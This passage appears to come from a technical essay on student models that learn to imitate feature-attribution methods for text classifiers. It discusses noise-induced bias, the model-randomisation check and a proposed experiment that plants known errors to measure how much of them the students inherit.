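Discretising also turns some random noise into bias. Suppose LIME gives a word a score of 0.1 in 60% of runs and −0.3 in the other 40%. The average is −0.06, so a regression student learns that the word counts slightly against the label. A student trained on the sign of each run predicts "positive", because that sign is more common. The problem would be smaller if the scores were spread more symmetrically around their average. A developer can avoid it by averaging several runs before discretising, but this uses extra computation per label, which noisy labels were meant to save.

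A rule that labels words "neutral" only when they score exactly zero can also mislabel irrelevant words. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, the eight irrelevant words in the ten-word review score about 0.008 when either "great" or "superb" is enough and about −0.008 when both are needed. Unless LIME limits how many words get a score, the rule would label these words as weak evidence for the prediction in the first case and against it in the second.

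Unfamiliar inputs are another risk. A student that receives only the text has to extrapolate, whereas the teacher runs the task model on these inputs, though its explanations of them are also imperfect. The student models trained by Yang and colleagues and by Covert and colleagues did keep some of their accuracy on new data.

Training also adds its own randomness, as Yang and colleagues found when they retrained their student models. *Learning to Explain* calls this variation a key challenge for the approach.

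### When the task model changes

An Empirical Explainer reads only the text, so it returns the same scores after a developer updates the task model. The only information L2E receives about the task model is its predicted label, so L2E's scores for a text can change only if that label changes.

These students therefore fail the model-randomisation check, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2018. The check replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and requires the explanations to change. L2E's explanations would change only for texts whose predicted label changed. This could look like a partial pass, but a fair comparison holds the label fixed, and the explanations would then stay the same. Fixing this requires retraining the student on the new model's attribution scores.

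Teachers don't fully pass the check either. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports a version of it on four text datasets with four pretrained encoders. The paper compares the top 25% of tokens for a trained classifier with the top 25% for the same classifier retrained with a different seed, and with the top 25% for a version that keeps the trained encoder but has random weights in the classification layers on top. The table gives the tokens in both selections as a percentage of the tokens in either, averaged over all 16 combinations of dataset and encoder. Two random selections would score about 14.

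| Method | Overlap with a retrained classifier | Overlap with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

A faithful method should score high in the first column and low in the second, and only Kernel SHAP comes close. The test is less severe than full randomisation because the encoder keeps most of what it learned in training, which may explain part of the high overlap. A student that takes only the text as input would score 100 in both columns.

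The first column also shows that a routine retraining can make a student's training labels out of date, even if accuracy and most predictions don't change. The two trained classifiers agreed on the vast majority of predictions, and Zafar and colleagues compared explanations only for those. The top tokens of integrated gradients still overlapped by only 56. Integrated gradients draws no random samples, so sampling can't explain this, although it may have lowered the figure for Kernel SHAP.

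In the follow-up to L2E on Amazon reviews, reusing old explanations reduced faithfulness only slightly, though the study used one teacher and a gradual series of updates.

Failing the randomisation check doesn't prove that a student is wrong about the model it trained on. A stored table of perfectly faithful scores would fail too. Expected gradients can also fail. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* constructs a set of digit images in which scattered noise encodes the class, so that the method produces the same picture for an accurate network and a random one. The check mainly shows that a student's explanations won't reflect a change in the task model. A developer can monitor this by running the teacher on a few hundred new texts after each update and comparing the student's error with its error before the update.

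AT2 is less exposed because it uses the current model's attention weights, although the way it combines them could become outdated. When a language model explains itself, any change to its behaviour also changes the explainer, which may help or hurt depending on the training.

### Planting a known error

Much of this account is inference, because none of the studies took a known distortion of LIME or integrated gradients and checked whether a student reproduced it. They measured how LIME's scores depend on the bandwidth, how models react to masked text and how closely students match their teachers. Covert and colleagues come nearest with SGD-Shapley, whose biased labels produced a worse student. But that bias was inherent in the method, and they didn't measure how much of it each prediction retained.

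An experiment could do this directly. Compute a set of attribution scores, then make a second copy with a known error $\delta$ added to some of them. Train one student on each copy and call their predictions $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{planted}}$. On new texts, the retained share of the error is

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta\,(s_{\text{planted}} - s_{\text{clean}})\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta^2\bigr]},$$

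which is 1 if the student reproduces the error completely and 0 if none of it remains. For an ideal student trained with squared error, $r$ equals the share of the error that the student can predict from its input.

Three versions would test the main claims:

- Add 0.2 to every occurrence of "film". The error is fully predictable, so $r$ should be close to 1 however many texts the student trains on.
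- Add 0.2 to "film" in a tenth of reviews, chosen by a scrambled code computed from the text. The error is fixed for each review but practically unpredictable, so the ideal student adds 0.02 everywhere and $r$ is 0.1. A much higher value on the training reviews would mean that the student had memorised its labels.
- Add 0.2 to "film" only in reviews that mention a sequel, and vary how many do. The error is now rare but predictable. If $r$ falls as such reviews become rarer, the student is smoothing over them, and it would probably smooth over a rare but genuine pattern too.

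The same measure works for real distortions. One can label the texts twice, either with LIME at bandwidths of 0.1 and 0.25 or with integrated gradients using padding and mask tokens as the two baselines, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the two sets of scores. If these distortions recur across texts, as the argument above assumes, $r$ should be high. LIME would need enough masked copies of each text for the difference to reflect the bandwidths rather than sampling noise.

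Each student should be trained from several random seeds, because differences between seeds add scatter to $r$ but don't bias it on average. For students that learn five labels, one would count how many of the labels that the planted error changed also change in the student's output.

The students with planted errors would also show whether the usual faithfulness tests can detect such errors. If the student that overrates "film" scores as well as the clean one on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a good score on those measures wouldn't rule out an inherited error of that size.
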